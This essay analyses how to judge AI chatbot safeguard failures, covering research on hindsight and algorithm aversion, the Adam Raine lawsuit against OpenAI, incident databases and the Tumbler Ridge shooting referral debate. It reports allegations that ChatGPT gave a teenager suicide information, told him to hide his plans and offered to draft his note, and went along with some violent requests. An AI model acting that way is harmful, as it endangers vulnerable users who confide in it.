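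Later work has supported the general idea, but not every experiment behind it. Tversky and Kahneman had also reported that people overestimate how many words begin with a letter such as K, because such words are easier to recall than words with K in third place. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in 1998 and did not find the predicted bias. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) did find that people judge risks of death partly by recalling cases, but the cases that mattered most were deaths among their own family, friends and acquaintances. It is therefore less clear how much news coverage distorts people's estimates. A few lawsuits over chatbots are easier to recall than deaths that never happened, so people probably overestimate how often these safeguards fail, but we can't tell from the old experiments by how much.

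One named teenager can outweigh many anonymous ones, but does not always do so. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people a chance to donate money they had just earned by filling in a survey. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. People who received both the story and the statistics gave only $1.43. People who were taught about this *identifiable victim effect* gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones.

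The identifiable victim effect has replicated much less well than outcome bias. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no effect, with whether people read about an identifiable victim explaining at most 0.3% of the variation in their responses. A large replication of a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov also found no effect. It would therefore be unwise to argue that the public overreacts to failed safeguards because the victims are identifiable. Even if the effect were reliable, how much people give to charity is only indirect evidence of how they judge a company.

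### When a machine makes the mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a person or a statistical model, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen that it was more accurate than the human forecaster.

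Later findings suggest that people do not distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. Berger and colleagues found in *Watch Me Improve* (2021) that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but differently after getting to know them and seeing them err. The effect of familiarity was offset when people were shown that an adviser could learn. If aversion to algorithms comes from seeing them err, safeguards are likely to provoke it, because the public mostly sees their errors.

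However, some people are too lenient towards machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, teachers reviewed students' work alongside a score that the researchers had deliberately got wrong. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a human's. When the score was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

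Experiments on blame also conflict. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In the paper's own experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping or a bad weight-loss plan. Thirty-six percent put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the company, the user and the victim. Depending on how one counts, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. None of the cases involved suicide, but in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide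 the user and the victim are usually the same person, so a jury that wants to blame the AI could end up blaming the person who died.

When people see a series of an AI's results, they respond to both how serious its misses are and how many there are. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes experiments in which participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. In the third experiment, they gave the AI about 45 when it missed people directly in front of the train, and about 85 when it missed people far away and clear of the train's path. Ratings also fell as the number of images with misses rose. These responses are reasonable, but the public rarely sees such a series for a chatbot.

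Could one simply print the error rate next to the case? The nearest thing to a test is an experiment on medical negligence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a patient's brain:

| What the jurors learned about the brain scan | Share who sided with the patient |
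|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| An AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| An AI also missed the bleed, and jurors saw how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| An AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | nearly 75% |

Seeing a single error rate changed the verdict of about one juror in six. It made jurors more lenient but not necessarily more accurate, since an invented case has no known right answer. A company could also choose whichever rate makes its misses look unavoidable. Even so, this is decent evidence that people can use an error rate when given one, and it suggests that the failures of judgement above are partly due to missing information.

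The last row of the table also applies to chatbots, because a human reviewer who dismisses a classifier's flag on a user is in the radiologist's position. If the user later dies, anyone reading the record will see that the classifier was right and a person overruled it. In a follow-up experiment, covered in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan once, and 53% with one who had read it twice. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks such reactions discourage radiologists from ever disagreeing with the AI. Chatbot reviewers with the same fear would stop dismissing false alarms, even though that is the main reason to have them.

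### When a bad outcome is real evidence

We should still take outcomes into account when judging how likely they were. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next will be blue is 50%. The next ball is blue. That draw is evidence about what the urn contains, so it is right to think that blue had been more likely than it seemed. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the estimate should rise to 4/7, or 57%. Raising it to 90% would be an overreaction, but keeping it at 50% to avoid hindsight bias would also be a mistake.

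Baron and Hershey also argue that an outcome is irrelevant only if the judge already knows everything the decision-maker knew, which was true in their experiments but is rarely true elsewhere. Otherwise, a bad outcome is a reasonable first hint that somebody decided badly. They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. A company facing a lawsuit often has such a motive. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes American courts for having no systematic way to treat an outcome as evidence about the decision and for handling it differently from one area of law to the next.

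A single bad case can rationally change a reviewer's mind a great deal. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a chatbot's safeguard is careful and mishandles 1 in 1,000 dangerous conversations, and a 20% chance that it is careless and mishandles 1 in 100. She reads one dangerous conversation chosen at random and finds that the safeguard mishandled it. This is ten times as likely if the safeguard is careless, so the odds of carelessness rise from 1:4 to 10:4, and her 20% should become 71%.

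Now suppose she learns of a mishandled conversation from the news, and that one in every 1,000 mishandled conversations is reported there. If the chatbot has 1.2 million dangerous conversations a week, roughly as many as ChatGPT, a careful safeguard would produce about five such stories a month and a careless one about fifty. She was almost certain to see at least one either way, so her estimate that the safeguard is careless should stay at about 20%. But if the chatbot has only 1,200 dangerous conversations a month, a story is unlikely either way, but about ten times as likely if the safeguard is careless, so her estimate should rise to 71% again. One death linked to a small chatbot can therefore be much stronger evidence against its safeguard than one linked to ChatGPT.

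For ChatGPT, she would have to count news stories instead. Fifty a month would be strong evidence against the safeguard only if she is right that one mishandled conversation in 1,000 reaches the news. If the true share is one in 100, a careful safeguard would also produce fifty stories. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably rises as lawyers and journalists start looking for such cases.

What a chatbot wrote can be much better evidence that its safeguard was carelessly built than a user's death is. Suppose a transcript shows the chatbot urging a user to hide his plans from his family. If a carefully built safeguard would let that through less than once in several years, even with as many users as ChatGPT has, then this single transcript is strong evidence of carelessness, and equally strong whether or not the user died.

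## Deaths, lawsuits and incident databases

Most of the chatbot transcripts the public has seen came out through lawsuits. One of the most detailed is from the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August.

### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, so its claims are allegations unless OpenAI has confirmed them. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was writing that he felt lonely and had no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to explore his feelings. When he wrote that knowing he could kill himself calmed him, ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

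The family alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and ChatGPT continued the conversation. He wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it there. Five days before he died, ChatGPT offered to draft his suicide note.

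The lawsuit also includes figures from OpenAI's own moderation system, which, according to Tech Policy Press, flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family also counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reply recommending a suicide helpline would probably mention suicide too.

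OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. According to LexisNexis, OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused the product in ways the company could not foresee. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

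The two sides' accounts of the referrals are compatible. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, the family claims that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. If 100 referrals each answered a different flagged message, some 277 flagged messages got no referral. The main disagreement is whether a referral is enough. Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media told Tuquero (2025), a reporter for PolitiFact, that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt the harm.

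OpenAI says the family quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) notes that these cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling. That is a fair reason to seal the transcripts, but it means outsiders can see only the excerpts that each side chose.

On the day Adam's family sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows long, in a statement quoted by O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*. The statement was about ChatGPT in general and conceded nothing about Adam. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", so it presumably knew before the lawsuit, though perhaps not before April. Adam was an unusually heavy user, spending around four hours a day on ChatGPT by March, according to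 the family. In May 2026, OpenAI announced changes meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. At first, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss it. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly told ChatGPT instead to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The plaintiffs' summary, *News Alert* (2025), argues that these changes shift the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

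Anyone with the old policy documents can check the wording of these rules, but not the family's claim that OpenAI's motive was to get people to use ChatGPT more. Some clinicians would also defend the instruction to keep listening, because they think giving someone a phone number and then going silent can be poor care. The family adds that after the second change Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. But if his condition was getting worse, he might have written more under any rules. OpenAI could check whether messages containing self-harm language became more common among all its users that February.

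### From one lawsuit to thirty-three

By the end of 2025 there were at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026), in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, report that the suits concerned six adults and four minors, seven of whom had died by suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits involving teenagers, so a jury may never hear the evidence in those cases.

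San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve California cases against OpenAI in February and paused them until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported the request to coordinate them, and the Raines had opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Microsoft was also a defendant by August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

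The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (1 December 2026) reported 33 coordinated lawsuits. The two sides are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects how strict a standard OpenAI has to meet. States are suing separately, starting with Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on a single day in October, mainly over what OpenAI had told the public about safety.

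One of the newest cases is a useful contrast to Adam's. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems and says ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into bleak philosophical conversations. The family alleges that he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

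If that is accurate, OpenAI could not point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts, as it does in Adam's case. Long conversations may also explain less here, since Mathias's father speaks of only a few conversations over three months. The death came after OpenAI introduced parental controls and retrained its models, so the case concerns newer safeguards. But so far the public has heard mainly the family's side.

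### What a case file can reveal

By the family's figures, OpenAI's classifier flagged self-harm in Adam's messages hundreds of times. If those figures are right, the safeguard failed after the messages were flagged, and a more sensitive classifier would have made little difference. The classifier's sensitivity, or any other average error rate, could not have shown this because it does not track one user through the stages of a safeguard.

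A file can also help show what a company knew. The flags establish that OpenAI's computers held the information, but not that any employee saw it. A score above 90% means that a message is very probably about self-harm, but a novelist's message could get the same score. To judge whether OpenAI should have stepped in, we would want to know how many other accounts had 23 such flags. OpenAI could easily have had someone read a few hundred accounts, but with a million it would have needed some other way of choosing among them. OpenAI can count them, but the number does not appear in public reports on the case.

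Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for self-harm. If true, this should count heavily against the company, since it suggests that a fix would have taken little engineering work. The larger drawback might have been for users, because cutting off a suicidal person could also do harm.

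A gentler fix would have been for a person to review any account with many high-confidence flags, or for OpenAI to alert a parent. OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, five months after Adam died. Tuquero asked how long the company had been working on its parental controls and got no answer, so it is hard to say whether they could have been ready in time. Hindsight may also make either precaution look more obvious than it was.

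### Whether he would have lived

"ChatGPT did not cause his death" could mean that Adam would have died even if he had never used it, or that he would have died even if it had answered him well. The second claim matters more for judging the safeguard. The family's best evidence against it is probably the message in which he hoped someone would find the sign and stop him. A reply that encouraged him to let his family know might have saved his life, but this can't be tested.

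OpenAI's evidence about his earlier suicidal thoughts raises the chance that he would have died anyway, but not to near certainty. Even among people treated at a hospital for self-harm, only about 2% die by suicide within a year. Frances and colleagues expect chatbot companies to argue also that heavy chatbot use can be a symptom of an illness rather than its cause. They also think that, with little research to go on, experts for each side will have to argue over causation case by case.

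Statistics alone could not settle such a case even if we had much better ones. Suppose a chatbot makes its users *R* times as likely to die by suicide as they would otherwise be, and saves nobody. The share of users' suicides that it caused is then

*(R − 1) ÷ R*

If the chatbot doubles the risk, it caused half the deaths. If it raises the risk by 5%, which at ChatGPT's size would mean about 70 extra deaths a week, it caused just under 5% of the deaths. In that case, without other evidence, the chatbot would probably not be responsible for any given death. A product could therefore kill thousands of people a year while the company truthfully said of each death that it would probably have happened anyway. Transcripts matter so much because they can show that the chatbot is far more likely to have caused a particular death than the average one.

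The lawsuits are even less informative about how often safeguards fail. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A population that size would have well over a thousand suicides a week even if ChatGPT had no effect. The 33 lawsuits include only cases in which somebody found the conversations, blamed the chatbot and reached a lawyer. Mathias's family waited three months without news while Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and only later contacted American lawyers. Other families may have given up or never thought to look for such conversations.

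Frances and colleagues mention that lawyers now advertise for clients in these cases. The number of coordinated suits could therefore have risen from 12 to 33 within a year even if ChatGPT had become safer. People whom a chatbot helped do not sue, so court files leave them out, including those who say in surveys that it saved their lives.

### Counting cases in incident databases

Incident databases collect large numbers of such cases. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles they happen to have read. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that groups news stories and uses a language model to sort them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, along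 with 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could have led to harm.

A harm has to pass six filters before it appears in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it. The database then has to receive the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. Sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers are more likely to pass most of these filters than slow harms to people whom no journalist interviews. These advantages multiply, so if one kind of harm is twice as likely as another to pass each filter, it will be over-represented in the database by a factor of 2⁶, or 64.

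Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous for Americans who seek support about suicide or self-harm. They searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and then looked at what the matching entries contained:

| Database and year | Matching entries | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, 2024 | 8 | 1 case |
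| OECD monitor, 2025 | 77 | 3 cases, with 4 people harmed |
| AI Incident Database, 2024 | 2 | 2 suicides |
| AI Incident Database, 2025 | 12 | 6 individual cases, 3 reports of safety tests, 3 composite stories |

A nearly tenfold increase in the OECD monitor shrank to a rise from one case to three. Many of the other entries were duplicates. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so one death can look like several incidents if newspapers cover it again when the family sues and when the company responds. Other entries were composite stories, which discuss a general problem or many cases at once.

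Composite stories distorted the counts even more in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry described, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that came from two entries, one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms and the other about OpenAI's own announcement of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. A company that publishes figures about distressed users can thus look far more dangerous than one that doesn't.

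The OECD database had too many entries, but the cleaned count can still be too low. By November 2025, families had sued OpenAI over five deaths, yet the cleaned entries for that year contain only three cases. Perhaps journalists covered several of the lawsuits in one story, and the cleaning removed it because it combined multiple cases.

To measure risk, even a perfect count of cases must be divided by the number of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of American conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. A rise from one case to three is what we would expect if the risk per conversation had stayed the same, but with only four cases, chance could have produced almost any trend.

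Without relying on those few cases, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that badly handled conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the share handled badly fell from 60% to about 33%. By this estimate, chatbots harmed more people in total but became safer per conversation. The totals are probably much too high, because they are based on error rates that OpenAI measured on deliberately difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues also assume that other companies' chatbots did about as well as ChatGPT. The direction of the trend is more believable than its size, but they give only a 59% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew.

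### Treating cases as signals

Mengesha and colleagues name drug safety among the fields where monitoring incidents has made people safer. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because they receive reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers that somebody fell ill after taking a medicine, usually without knowing how many others took it and stayed well. They treat a cluster of reports as a *signal*, a reason to run a proper study, rather than as proof or a measure of risk.

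In 1999, about a year after the United States licensed its first rotavirus vaccine for infants, the authorities had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. They recommended suspending the vaccine's use, and researchers then compared babies who had the obstruction with babies who did not. The vaccine did increase the risk, by roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

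Signals can also be misleading, especially about suicide. After reports of suicidal behaviour among people taking varenicline, a drug that helps smokers quit, the US Food and Drug Administration put its most serious warning on the drug in 2009. But smokers already have a higher risk of suicide, and quitting can itself lower mood. A trial of about 8,000 smokers later found no significant increase in serious psychiatric side effects, and the agency removed the warning in 2016. People who confide in chatbots at night may likewise already be at high risk.

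One common way to find signals needs no count of users at all. Analysts calculate a *proportional reporting ratio*:

*share of reports about this product that mention the harm ÷ the same share for all other products*

Suppose a public register held 400 reports about one companion chatbot, and 60 of them (15%) concerned self-harm, compared with 5% of the reports about other chatbots. The ratio of the two percentages would be 3. Drug regulators often look into a ratio above 2 if it is based on at least a few reports. The companion chatbot might be dangerous, or it might just have more teenage users. Publicity can also raise the ratio. If a famous lawsuit prompted another 60 self-harm reports about the same chatbot, the ratio would rise to 5.2 without any change in the product.

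Chatbots would be harder to monitor this way in some respects. Doctors know where to report a suspected drug reaction, but they and coroners may never see a dead patient's chats. Companies also keep changing their models, so a signal found for GPT-4o may be of little use in judging its successors. And suicide is common enough that deaths alone are a poor signal among hundreds of millions of users.

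In another respect, chatbots would be much easier to monitor than drugs, because a chatbot company often has a complete written record of what its product said. A register could therefore collect reports of dangerous replies instead of deaths, including replies to people who survived. If a report described a chatbot asking a user to hide his plans from his family, the company could search its logs for similar replies, have clinicians read a random sample of the matches, and estimate how often such replies occur. Unlike a drug company, which can't repeat a patient's case, it could also run the same conversation through its current model a thousand times and count the bad answers.

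This would measure how often failures like the one in Adam's case happen, but not how many people died as a result. The main obstacle is that the companies hold the logs. Mengesha and colleagues note that European law requires some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports.

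## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the threshold for calling the police

No one has shown that any OpenAI employee read Adam Raine's flagged messages while he was alive. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, however, employees read a user's flagged conversations and argued about calling the police, but did not call. Eight months later, the user killed eight people. Because the classifier had caught the first danger sign, the dispute is mostly about the *referral threshold*, the level of apparent danger at which a company reports a user to the police.

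### From the first flag to the lawsuits

Jesse Van Rootselaar lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025 she spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees debated how to respond. Some thought the messages could signal real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

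On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educator before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted 27 other people wounded.

Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, acknowledged this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if the company found it today. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

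Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that month. Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

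### What reviewers could see in June 2025

To judge the June decision without hindsight bias, we have to set aside the shooting. O'Leary wrote that the reviewers did not identify credible and imminent planning. She said OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the old criteria, reviewers probably looked for something close to those three details, and the messages presumably lacked at least one.

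If so, the reviewers may have applied their rule correctly. The attack was eight months away, so in June it probably wasn't imminent in any ordinary sense. The rule itself is easier to criticise. Imminence matters a great deal when deciding whether to send a patrol car tonight, but less when deciding whether the police should know that someone in a particular town has spent days describing shootings, because they can combine that with their own records. At some point before the attack, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this, but they could have known that police often hold records a chatbot company can't see.

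How bad the messages looked is in dispute. Sharma (2026), British Columbia's attorney general, described them as "explicit, flagged threats", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province asked OpenAI for the chat history and OpenAI refused. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the June messages were more like a story about a shooting in an unnamed building or a threat against a named school, which would deserve very different responses.

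The disagreement among staff is the best evidence of what a careful person could have concluded at the time, because those employees did not know a shooting would follow. Some employees who read the messages worried about real violence and said so, which weakens any defence that nobody could have known. But others read the same messages and disagreed, so the dissent alone doesn't make the decision unreasonable.

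How much the dissent should count depends on how often the same employees wanted to call the police. If they urged it in only five cases that year, and one of those users went on to kill eight people, the leaders ignored an excellent warning, but if they urged it in 500, the leaders may have had no way to pick this case out. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of the Journal's reporting, describes a meeting at which staff wanted to alert the authorities more often than OpenAI's typical 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. So the disagreement seems to have been about the general threshold for calling the police as well as this one account.

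*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the executive the investigators report to, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon did not deny that investigators had wanted to call the police.

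The families who sued in April alleged that OpenAI stayed silent because a report would have exposed how many conversations about violence take place on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). British Columbia also alleges that leaders rejected their staff's advice, but its lawyers drew on the Journal's reporting as well as on whistleblowers, so the lawsuit is only partly independent support for the Journal's account. The leaders' decision is defensible if they made it to protect users' privacy, but disgraceful if they made it to protect the company's image. Internal emails and sworn testimony could probably settle which motive they had.

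### What came out afterwards

The second account may be a clearer failure than the decision not to call the police. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who come back, and it did not detect this one. We can count that as a miss without hindsight, because the system existed to catch such users.

Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, reviewed large parts of the chat history from both accounts. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings, which include long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and graphic images of violence and self-harm. ChatGPT refused some requests and went along with others. On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar's last exchanges with it were about when school shootings happen.

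Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and got no answer. The company says it did not know about the account until after the shooting. If its classifiers flagged nothing, they missed material that sounds at least as alarming as what they had caught in June. If they flagged the material, nobody connected the flags to a user whom reviewers had already discussed at length. Either way, a better referral threshold would not have fixed the problem.

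The ban may also have done less good than it seemed to. It cut OpenAI off from the one account it was watching, and it did not alert anyone who could have helped or stopped her. OpenAI has since announced a milder step, in which it may temporarily pause an account if ChatGPT ends several of the user's chats over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). A paused user can also open a new account, so this step too depends on OpenAI recognising people who return.

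In a letter written 16 days after the attack, O'Leary dated OpenAI's work with outside experts on new criteria to "several months ago". The company had apparently begun to doubt its old test before the shooting. This is to its credit, but O'Leary mentions no review of the accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence and not referred to the police. OpenAI says it reserves in-depth investigations for a limited subset of cases, so rereading the borderline ones should have been feasible. A review might have led OpenAI to refer the June account before February.

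Her assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today is weaker evidence than it sounds. She wrote it after the outcome was known, and a company is very unlikely to announce that its new criteria would miss the same account again. It would be more informative to know how many other accounts from June 2025 the new criteria would refer to the police.

British Columbia's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but we don't know how likely that was. The police had already visited the home and removed guns, and the attack still happened. A call from OpenAI might have led to treatment, a longer removal of the guns, or a note in a file. OpenAI argues that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, with police officers, mental-health providers and schools, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits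 belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI is using this argument to get the lawsuits out of California, but it is right about where the evidence is. The province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest, where officers could testify about what they would have done with a report in June 2025.

### What a lower threshold would cost

Calling the police more often, the obvious response to the shooting, could mean that OpenAI refers many harmless users for every attacker it catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT has 900 million users and ten of them will attack people in the next few months. If OpenAI's whole process, including human review, catches nine of the ten and wrongly refers only one harmless user in 100,000, it will make nine correct referrals and about 9,000 wrong ones.

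Only one referral in about 1,000 is right, even though the process handles 99.999% of harmless users correctly. For half the referrals to be right, the process could wrongly refer at most one harmless user in 100 million. No test of reasonable size could confirm an error rate that low, and human reviewers reading ambiguous messages are unlikely to achieve it.

OpenAI would not have to choose between this process and doing nothing. It could set the threshold at several levels, again with invented numbers:

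| Threshold | Attackers referred, out of 10 | Harmless users referred | Extra harmless users for each extra attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user reveals a target, means and timing | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Reviewers see a serious risk without all three | 5 | 500 | 160 |
| Any sustained interest in committing violence | 9 | 9,000 | 2,125 |

The last column is the one to use when deciding whether to move the threshold. On average, the loosest rule refers 1,000 harmless people for each attacker, which some people might accept. But a company that already uses the middle rule would refer another 2,125 harmless people for each of the last four attackers, more than twice the average. After a shooting, the public sees the attacker whom a looser rule would have caught, but not the harmless people it would also have referred.

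Whether there are too many wrong referrals depends on how much harm each one does and how much good a correct one does. Suppose that each attacker would kill two people on average and that referring an attacker prevents the attack one time in three. The loosest rule would then save six lives for 9,000 wrong referrals, or one life for every 1,500. Many people would think that well worth it if a wrong referral meant that an officer looked up a name and closed the file. But if it meant sending armed police to someone's door, some of those 1,500 visits could lead to injuries or deaths.

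This suggests setting a lower threshold for sharing information with the police than for sending officers. In Van Rootselaar's case, a check of police records might have shown the earlier visits and the removal of the guns, depending on when they happened. Neither OpenAI nor the police could have connected that history to the conversations alone. But the police would also end up with records of thousands of innocent people's most disturbing conversations, and someone with an earlier mental-health call on file would attract more suspicion than someone without one for writing the same words.

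### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI reported about 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million users. Even if every referral was a mistake, that would be far fewer errors than the 9,000 made by the invented process. On this evidence, OpenAI is not referring large numbers of harmless users to the police, but it could still be missing most of the dangerous ones.

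We also can't work out the precision by comparing the 200 referrals with ten mass attackers, because many referrals probably concern threats against a former partner or a relative, which are much more common than school shootings. The share of referrals that were right could be 5% or 90%.

The Journal's figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year is a rough baseline. Two hundred a quarter is a pace of 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many. ChatGPT's audience grew far too little to explain this. Unless its users became much more violent, OpenAI must have lowered its threshold, improved its detection or both. It probably would not have referred most of this summer's cases under its old practice.

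OpenAI wrote that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and Rijo looked at the two news stories it linked in support. One covers a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accuse of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in detention before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun in June, so OpenAI made that referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

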